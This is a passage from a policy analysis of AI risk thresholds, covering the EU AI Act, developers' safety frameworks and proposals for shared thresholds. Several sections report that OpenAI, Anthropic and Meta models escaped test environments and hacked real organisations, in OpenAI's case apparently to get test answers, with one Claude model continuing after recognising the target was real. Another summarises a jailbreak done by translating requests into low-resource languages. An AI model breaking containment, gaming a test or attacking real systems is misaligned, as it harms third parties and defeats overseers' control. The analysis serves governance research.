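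To make the first route easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The Commission must revise the number when technical progress makes it outdated, but the original was still in force in late July 2026. The presumption works rather like the sulphur recorder near the Trail smelter, in that a measurement triggers duties before anyone has proved a danger.

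The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The developer may argue that, exceptionally, its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as a systemic risk, so the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In those cases the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

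Under the second route, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, test results and autonomy, the tools it can use, and its types of input and output, such as biological sequences. The final criteria concern the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users "established in the Union" have access to the model. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users, without specifying their location.

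Designation does not stop a developer from releasing a model, but Article 55 requires the developer to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

### Harm that falls wholly outside the Union

If a model's only serious danger were to power grids in South America, the Commission's authority to designate it would depend on how one reads several provisions together.

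The definition of systemic risk is the strongest argument against designation. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, "having a significant impact on the Union market", which may come from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On the most natural reading, even harm to health or safety has to affect the Union market. Deaths abroad would then count only through their consequences for Europe, such as interrupted trade, and a disaster in a country that trades little with the EU might hardly count.

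Article 1, which states the law's purpose, gives some support to this reading. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Act protects people "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". But "in the Union" could describe either the effects or the systems. If it describes the systems, the Act could also address harm that a model sold in Europe does elsewhere.

The case for designation begins with Article 51, which is based on what a model can do and does not mention where its victims live. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, says that a model should count as a systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Another, Recital 110, lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public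 health without any geographic limit.

The rules for the scientific panel support the same reading. Article 90 lets the panel alert the AI Office if a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or if it meets the conditions of Article 51. The second ground would add little if Article 51 already required a risk at Union level. However, the two grounds might differ in how concrete the risk must be rather than where it falls. The recitals are not decisive either, because EU courts use them to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

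The Commission could probably designate the model in the example. The model's capabilities would qualify it, and the developer could avoid designation only by pointing to the model's specific characteristics. The location of potential victims is not normally a characteristic of a model, although a developer might have a better argument if the model worked only in a language that few Europeans speak.

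The duties after designation are narrower. A developer that has to reduce risks at Union level could study attacks on European grids and ignore those in South America. This would often make no difference, since a model that refuses to help attack one grid will usually refuse to help attack another, but it would matter for dangers that depend on local equipment, languages or politics.

| Provision | What counts | Geographic limit |
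|---|---|---|
| Article 51, capabilities | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | None |
| Article 51, presumption | More than 10^25 training operations | None |
| Annex XIII, business users | At least 10,000 | Established in the Union |
| Annex XIII, end-users | Number of registered users | Not stated |
| Article 3, systemic risk | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Impact on the Union market, in the most natural reading |
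| Article 55, main duty | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | "At Union level" |

California's SB 53 puts no geographic limit on the deaths it covers, but its computing threshold is higher than the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the European duties but not the Californian ones, even if most of its potential victims lived outside Europe.

### Reaching foreign developers through the market

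The EU has some developers, such as the French company Mistral, but most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. A dangerous model would harm Europeans, while much of the profit lost through a mistaken restriction would be lost outside the EU. The importing-country calculation suggested that a bloc in this position may choose a stricter threshold than the developers' home country. The EU's computing figure is lower than California's, which is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it because the two laws impose different duties.

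The European Commission can set conditions for selling to Europeans, though it cannot license a laboratory in San Francisco. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the developer's own employees can see. The regulation also lets it make the developer turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage.

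Since such an order would not stop attacks from abroad, the EU's safety depends largely on whether developers change their practices worldwide. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices. She argued that a company will follow EU rules worldwide if it cannot afford to leave the European market and separate versions of its product would cost more than a single strict one.

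Companies responded differently to the EU's new data protection law. In 2018 Microsoft offered the law's main rights to consumers everywhere, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

AI companies have repeatedly delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain. In 2024 Meta did not offer developers in the EU the versions of its Llama models that can interpret images. Apple's main AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. But these decisions mostly concerned privacy and competition law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. They show that companies can hold a product back from one region, but they are weak evidence of how companies will respond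 to the AI Act.

Evidence that the Act has changed behaviour worldwide is no stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in 2025 to follow the Commission's code of practice on general-purpose models, while Meta refused. The three that agreed had already published their own safety frameworks, so they might have run similar tests without a European law.

The Brussels effect is likely to be stronger for duties to test and secure a model than for rules on its answers or release. A developer tests a model once before selling it in many countries, and protects one set of weights against theft, so it would save little by doing either less carefully for customers outside Europe. It can much more easily vary release dates and filters on the model's answers by region. People outside the EU should therefore gain more from a European duty to test than from a European ban.

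A strict European threshold could also do harm if it spread, because the importing country in the worked example restricts some models that the world would be better off leaving unrestricted. The Act poses less of this risk than a European licensing system would, because its ordinary duties allow models to stay on sale.

Market access gives the Commission less influence over a model that its developer does not plan to sell widely. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* summarises an argument that the AI Office could seek oversight of Anthropic's Mythos if the company planned to deploy it in the EU. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, pointed out that from August 2026 developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary,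 for access. At the time, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off safeguards that its products normally have. The models apparently broke in only to get the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated.

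Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services, but it found no evidence of wider damage to them.

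The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

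The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by then had noticed the intrusion. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic is cautious about concluding from only three incidents that newer models behave better. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' aims match what people intend. Axios reports that Meta has also said one of its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

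A threshold that takes effect when a company releases a model would have come too late for these incidents, because the harm occurred before release. Developers may keep a model inside the company for a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. To prevent harm from testing, a regulator needs a threshold that applies to tests, with requirements for containment and monitoring.

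### Where the victims were

Hugging Face is an American company headquartered in New York. Its founders are French, it has a large office in Paris, and developers around the world use its platform. Anthropic has not named the three organisations or their countries, and OpenAI has not named the four services. Apart from Hugging Face's French operations, no public information shows whether any victim is connected to the EU.

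The location of the victims affects what the Act requires. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A short intrusion into a software company might not meet the first three criteria, but if it exposed Europeans' personal data, it might meet the last, and the developer would have a stronger duty to report it.

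### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks of the most advanced models. The Next Web reports that Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning about two of the four systemic risks the Commission had identified.

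OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews reporting. On 9 October Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The topics included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot leave.

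People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had hit any organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The same people expected formal investigations to begin in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had received and was assessing both companies' replies.

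The Commission can fine a company that it finds has broken the rules up to 3% of its yearly sales. It must first send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. A developer that sells widely in Europe would usually be better off paying a fine of that size than leaving the market.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Recital 25 confirms that the exclusion covers tests of future products as well as pure science. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. MLex (2026) reports that in September lawmakers and legal experts were already debating whether the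 EU should update the law to cover the testing phase.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The models did reach the real world, but an accidental escape fits that definition poorly, since neither company meant to test its models on real organisations.

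The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale. OpenAI's latest publicly available model at the time of the test was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market by then, the test did not precede its release. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the answer depends on when each incident occurred and when Anthropic first offered the model in Europe.

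Article 55 may give the Commission a way around the exemption. It requires developers of designated models to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then be punishing a company that sells in Europe for poor risk assessment, without claiming authority over every experiment in its laboratory. The warning signs that OpenAI saw weeks before the break-in could support such a case. Lawyers who doubt the Act's reach can answer that Article 2(8) excludes testing from the whole Act, including Article 55.

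OpenAI's research prototype is the hardest case for the Commission, because OpenAI never planned to sell it. Pistillo, writing before the incidents, argues that the Act can apply when a company uses a system internally. The definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which could cover an American company whose staff in Europe use an unreleased model. But Pistillo thinks the Act probably doesn't cover testing before internal deployment. A prototype that researchers had only tested would therefore probably be exempt.

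To interpret the Act's exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research, Pistillo also compares the Act with the EU's law on chemicals, which gives lighter treatment to scientific research under "controlled conditions". A test from which the models escaped was evidently not well controlled, but the separate exclusion for testing before release does not require control.

The victims' location might matter here too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer's obligations can cover a model it uses only for internal processes, if those processes affect the rights of people in the Union. A break-in that exposed Europeans' data arguably affects those rights. This may be one reason the Commission asked about EU-based victims, although no official has said so.

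### A customer's power and a victim's power

The Act gives the Commission power over companies because they sell in Europe, whether or not they have harmed Europeans. Suppose a developer with many European customers tested a model carelessly and the model broke into companies in Brazil. The Commission could demand documents and, if the exemption did not apply, impose a fine. If the developer had no European business and its model broke into companies in Germany, the Act would give the Commission little power to act. Germany could still investigate the hacking as a crime, and it could complain that the state of origin had failed in its duty of due diligence. Both would be slower than a request for information and might require help from the government of the developer's country.

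Most countries could not copy the European approach with the same effect. A developer that makes 1% of its sales in a country loses little by leaving, and it will leave if compliance costs more than its profit there. Small countries could have more influence by adopting one rule and enforcing it together, as EU members do.

Even the EU has more power to request information than to prevent a dangerous test. The Commission obtained written replies from two American companies without showing that anyone in Europe had suffered harm, something the victims of the Trail smelter's smoke could not have done. But the requests came months after the break-ins. To prevent another break-in, the Commission would need developers to prove that a test environment is secure before they use it. If European lawmakers narrowed the exemption to require this, companies that plan to sell in the EU would have a reason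 to comply. A company could still build and test a model only for use elsewhere, and Europeans would remain exposed if the model escaped.

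## Developers' own thresholds: does harm abroad count in practice?

Foreign governments have little control over a model before its release, so people abroad depend mainly on rules its developer sets for itself. Anthropic published the first such rules for frontier models in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These rules, called safety frameworks, list dangerous capabilities and how the company will respond to each. The leading frameworks mostly define harm without regard to where it occurs. If developers discount harm to foreigners, they do so when they test models, choose safeguards and decide who gets access.

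### How the frameworks define harm

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One threshold concerns models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic wants the benefits of its models to exceed their harms "from the perspective of the world at large", which implies a foreign weight of 1, meaning that harm abroad counts as much as harm at home.

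OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, uses California's much lower figures.

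Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 for severe risks to public safety and national security. It sets red lines that models should not cross and yellow lines that give early warning. "National security" could mean only China's, although a public safety risk such as an epidemic would threaten China wherever it began.

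| Framework | Harm it covers | Limit by place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident | None |
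| Google DeepMind, September 2025, cyber threshold | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None in the threshold's wording |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Severe risks to public safety and national security | Not stated |

A definition that counts harm in any country can still favour rich countries. An attack that destroyed a full year of Kenya's economic output would cause less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would meet OpenAI's 2025 definition only through the deaths and injuries it caused.

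The definitions also leave much to judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. A company could therefore treat a disaster abroad as less severe than the same disaster at home without breaking its own rules.

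Practice can also be stricter than the written policy. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It postponed setting one and then dropped the category in February 2026, as Anterola and colleagues note. Yet it released Mythos 5, its best model for hacking, only to approved organisations.

### Paying for harm abroad

A company has a financial reason to count foreign victims if courts make it compensate them. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide held a majority stake in the plant. Victims sued in New York, but a judge sent the case to India, and in 1989 the company settled there for $470 million. The US Supreme Court later narrowed an old statute that foreigners had used to sue companies over human rights abuses abroad.

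People harmed by AI might have more success in court. The New York judge considered India more suitable partly because the plant, the witnesses and the records were there. For a model trained in California, the engineers and test results would be in the United States. Other courts have also become more open to claims over harm abroad. In November 2025 the High Court in London held the mining company BHP liable for a 2015 dam collapse in Brazil that killed 19 people.

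From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will explicitly cover software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. The rules cover injury and damage to private property, but not a company's lost business. They also don't help victims in countries without similar laws.

In the worked example, a developer's threshold could depend heavily on how courts treat harm to foreigners. Suppose the developer bears 30% of the loss from a mistaken restriction, and 10% of the harm from a dangerous model would occur in its home country. If courts make it pay for 50% of the harm at home but only 5% of the harm abroad, and nothing else restrains it, its threshold is about 3.1%. If they made it pay for 50% of the harm everywhere, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%. That is stricter than the global threshold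 of 1%, because the developer ignores what its customers lose when it restricts a useful model.

But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying 5 units of damages, its threshold is about 5.7% under either rule. For the largest disasters, better access to courts would therefore do little to change the developer's decisions, and people in its home country would be nearly as badly protected as foreigners.

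### Governments with power over a developer

Foreign regulators can influence a developer that needs their market. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions advice from the US government and its partners, and its 2026 framework also names the European Commission. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its Preparedness Framework and left them to its usage policies. Harmful manipulation, including election interference, reappears in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's public summary of how it complies with the European code of practice. OpenAI seems to have restored a category it had chosen to leave out because of European law, although it describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory.

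Smaller countries have no comparable way to add the dangers that worry them most. The US government can order a company to withdraw a model, as its June 2026 directive showed. A developer therefore has good reason to listen more carefully to the US government than to Kenya's, even if its staff care equally about people in both countries.

Outside their safety frameworks, companies sometimes distinguish openly between people at home and abroad. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but it supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. That distinction concerned privacy and political freedom. Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy does not distinguish between people at home and abroad.

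### Safety tests in English

A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated GPT-4's answers back. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English.

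A result for GPT-4 is little guide to current models, since developers have had three years to correct the problem. In 2025, government institutes from nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the EU, tested two open models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so a developer that relies on automated grading may not notice a weakness in a language its staff don't speak. The tests covered privacy, intellectual property and several kinds of crime but did not focus on biological weapons, so they are weak evidence about the dangers behind most designation thresholds.

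Testing mainly in English can leave people at home as exposed as foreigners, because anyone can translate a request into Zulu, including someone planning an attack on Chicago. Even a developer that cared only about Americans would therefore have reason to test in other languages. It would have less reason to do so when the likely victims are the language's own speakers, as with fraud or election propaganda in Telugu.

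### Who gets to repair their software first

When a model becomes very good at finding software flaws, its developer can give defenders access before the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The launch partners it named all have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not publish a full list at the launch.

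People abroad also benefit from this work, since most of the world's servers run Linux. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose project is based in Canada. Starting with the largest software makers, most of which are American, made sense if the aim was to protect the most people quickly.

The choice works less well for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a local bank's own programs. Publishing a repair also tells attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that update slowly, such as a hospital with old equipment and few technicians, may be in more danger until they install it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period in which AI may favour defenders over attackers. If that is right, defenders who get access a few months late could miss much of the benefit.

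The list of partners is therefore some evidence that Anthropic prefers domestic organisations, but it does not show that the company values foreigners' safety less, because companies also find it easier to work with firms they know, under laws they understand. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's models.

### Customers, reputation and staff

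The leading developers sell worldwide. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, which gives the company a strong reason to care about foreigners as customers. But customers lose when a developer restricts a useful model, so a developer that considers their interests as customers will set a laxer threshold, unless they would also leave after a disaster. People who die in an epidemic may never have used the model, in which case the company loses no sales when they die.

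Reputation is more likely to make a company count victims abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, few of them American. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. American airlines flew the same plane, so their passengers had reason to worry too. An AI developer likewise sells much the same model everywhere. However, the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. It is also hard to trace a cyberattack to a particular AI model, whereas investigators knew which aircraft had crashed.

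Public comparisons between companies can add to this pressure before any disaster occurs. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when a poor rating makes it harder to recruit staff or deal with regulators.

Staff may also object to harm abroad on principle. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Almost all the people at risk from drone strikes were foreigners. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

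Employees can object to a danger only if they know about it. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete reports. They now receive versions with minimal redactions.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards, or decline to strengthen them, in response to what competitors do. The reason is leakage, meaning that a rival may supply the same capability anyway.

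Rivals' models mostly do not affect whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its highest weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, according to Anterola and colleagues. Because these baselines are fixed, a model is not exempt from designation when a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one.

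Competitors matter at the next step, when OpenAI decides what to do about a dangerous model. It may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but still lets it lower its safeguards toward that company's level. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

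Anthropic has three clauses about competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
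- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI research. If neither condition is met, these clauses do not require a delay, although Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do.

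Neither of the first two clauses applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The argument for continuing is strongest in that situation because leakage would be high. But that situation may also be the most likely one, and a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second clause.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without that promise. It also dropped its unilateral commitment to protect its models against theft by the most capable states, and now recommends such security for the whole industry. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (*Time*, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic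 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. A further reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive response.

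The earlier promise was weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to cross the same threshold. People still disagree about how to read the old texts. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter cites an earlier promise to delay "if needed" and thinks it would be strange to read this as depending on whether others delayed too.

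Even if both policies were conditional, they treat uncertainty differently. If Anthropic could not tell whether a rival had good safeguards, the old policy would have kept Anthropic's own strict requirements in place until it could show that the exception applied. The new policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Companies keep much of their safety work private, so this evidence will often be missing, and the new policy then allows Anthropic to go ahead.

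Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. They became more positive because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer that it admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also value its new risk reports, in which it must explain why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

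In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. That reassures people abroad only if they trust its judgement, because Anthropic has not promised to pause and they cannot hold it to doing so.

### Leakage or indifference?

Anthropic's argument does not depend on giving less weight to harm abroad, because leakage (the share of the harm that would happen anyway) raises the threshold even when that harm counts fully. But leakage has to be very high to justify releasing a model that is fairly likely to be dangerous. In the worked example, a developer that counts everyone equally should restrict a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous unless leakage is at least 76%, and a model with a 10% chance unless leakage is at least 91%. A competitor's model would make leakage that high only if it were about as capable, as easy to misuse and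 as widely available as the developer's own.

Pausing could also do harm through lost safety research, which would be a fixed loss like that from falling behind in a race. With 50% leakage, the threshold of a developer that counts harm to everyone is about 2%. If the lost research harmed the world as much as mistakenly restricting a harmless model, the threshold would rise to about 4%. This harm is much harder to check than leakage, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer.

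A company that cared nothing for foreigners could make the same argument, so the argument alone is not evidence of a company's motives. Its behaviour when leakage is low is better evidence. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead fits a real concern about leakage, since a company interested only in profit would want to exploit its lead. However, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until it has a clear lead, and Anthropic decides whether it has one.

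Support for rules that bind every developer is another useful sign. Such rules would reduce leakage, so a company sincerely worried about it should welcome them even if they cost it money. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge every relevant developer's safety case and that countries harmonise their standards. Williams and Freund think the company has done less to advance regulation than its own reasoning requires, though they acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult. Such support isn't conclusive either, because strict rules can also protect a large company from smaller competitors.

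The new policy does make leakage easier to examine. If Anthropic cites competitors' behaviour to justify continuing despite high risk across the industry, it must publish its comparison with them and get the decision approved by its board and an independent trust. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other developers already create. Foreign governments could use this information to check the company's reasoning, as far as the redactions allow.

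OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model suggests that a developer can slow down without waiting for others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, so it paused some work and slowed the model's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning of growing risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

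Slowing down for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and OpenAI had selfish reasons to do it. Its models had just broken into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, so a more capable model was a danger to the company itself. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which is expensive but does not stop a company from competing. The case therefore weakens the claim that competition rules out unilateral restraint, but not the narrower claim that one company cannot pause for long. OpenAI now wants the leading laboratories and governments to jointly control the pace of development.

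## Proposals for shared AI thresholds, and what each would change

To jointly slow dangerous development, governments and laboratories would first have to agree on which models are dangerous. Governments promised in 2024 to work on this. Since then, researchers have proposed common thresholds, trade penalties, compensation funds and warning systems, and the United States and China have begun to talk. In the worked example, each of these could change the weight a country gives to harm abroad, the amount of leakage, what states know about one another's models, or who pays for the damage.

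### The plan from Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for when an AI model's capabilities would pose severe risks without suitable precautions. Their statement gave two examples: a model that meaningfully helps people outside government obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The signatories included the United States, Britain, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China.

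The signatories hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable and set no threshold. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The developers, who had made a separate promise in Seoul, published thresholds, but each company chose its own. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found these thresholds so different that outsiders could hardly compare them or check whether a model had crossed one.

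The plan could have given foreign harm more weight, because Kenya and Nigeria would have had a say in which harms count as severe. It could also have reduced leakage between the signatories, though not through Chinese developers. But it did not commit any government to a numerical threshold or set a penalty for failing to agree on one, so governments faced no consequences when later summits turned to other subjects.

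### A common test for hacking

Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing number. By harmonisation they mean a common minimum together with a shared way of measuring, so a developer may be stricter than the minimum but not laxer. They work the method out most fully for hacking:

1. They estimate how much harm each type of attack does in a year, with and without AI. If anyone could buy access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, attacks would do about $68 billion of additional harm a year. Common crimes such as phishing account for about $50 billion of this.
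2. They adjust the figure for how the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1 and access for vetted customers as less. Published weights can count as more than 1, because users can remove the safeguards.
3. They compare the result with $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's SB 53. To stay below it, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level that public access creates.
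4. They choose a test that shows when a model has become dangerous. It simulates a company's network, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Extra safeguards become due once a model completes the whole attack at all, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

The four earlier models in the comparison never completed the attack, but two models released in April 2026 did. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 in the more recent of two evaluations. Both would have crossed the common threshold. In practice, OpenAI applied its own threshold to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no threshold for hacking.

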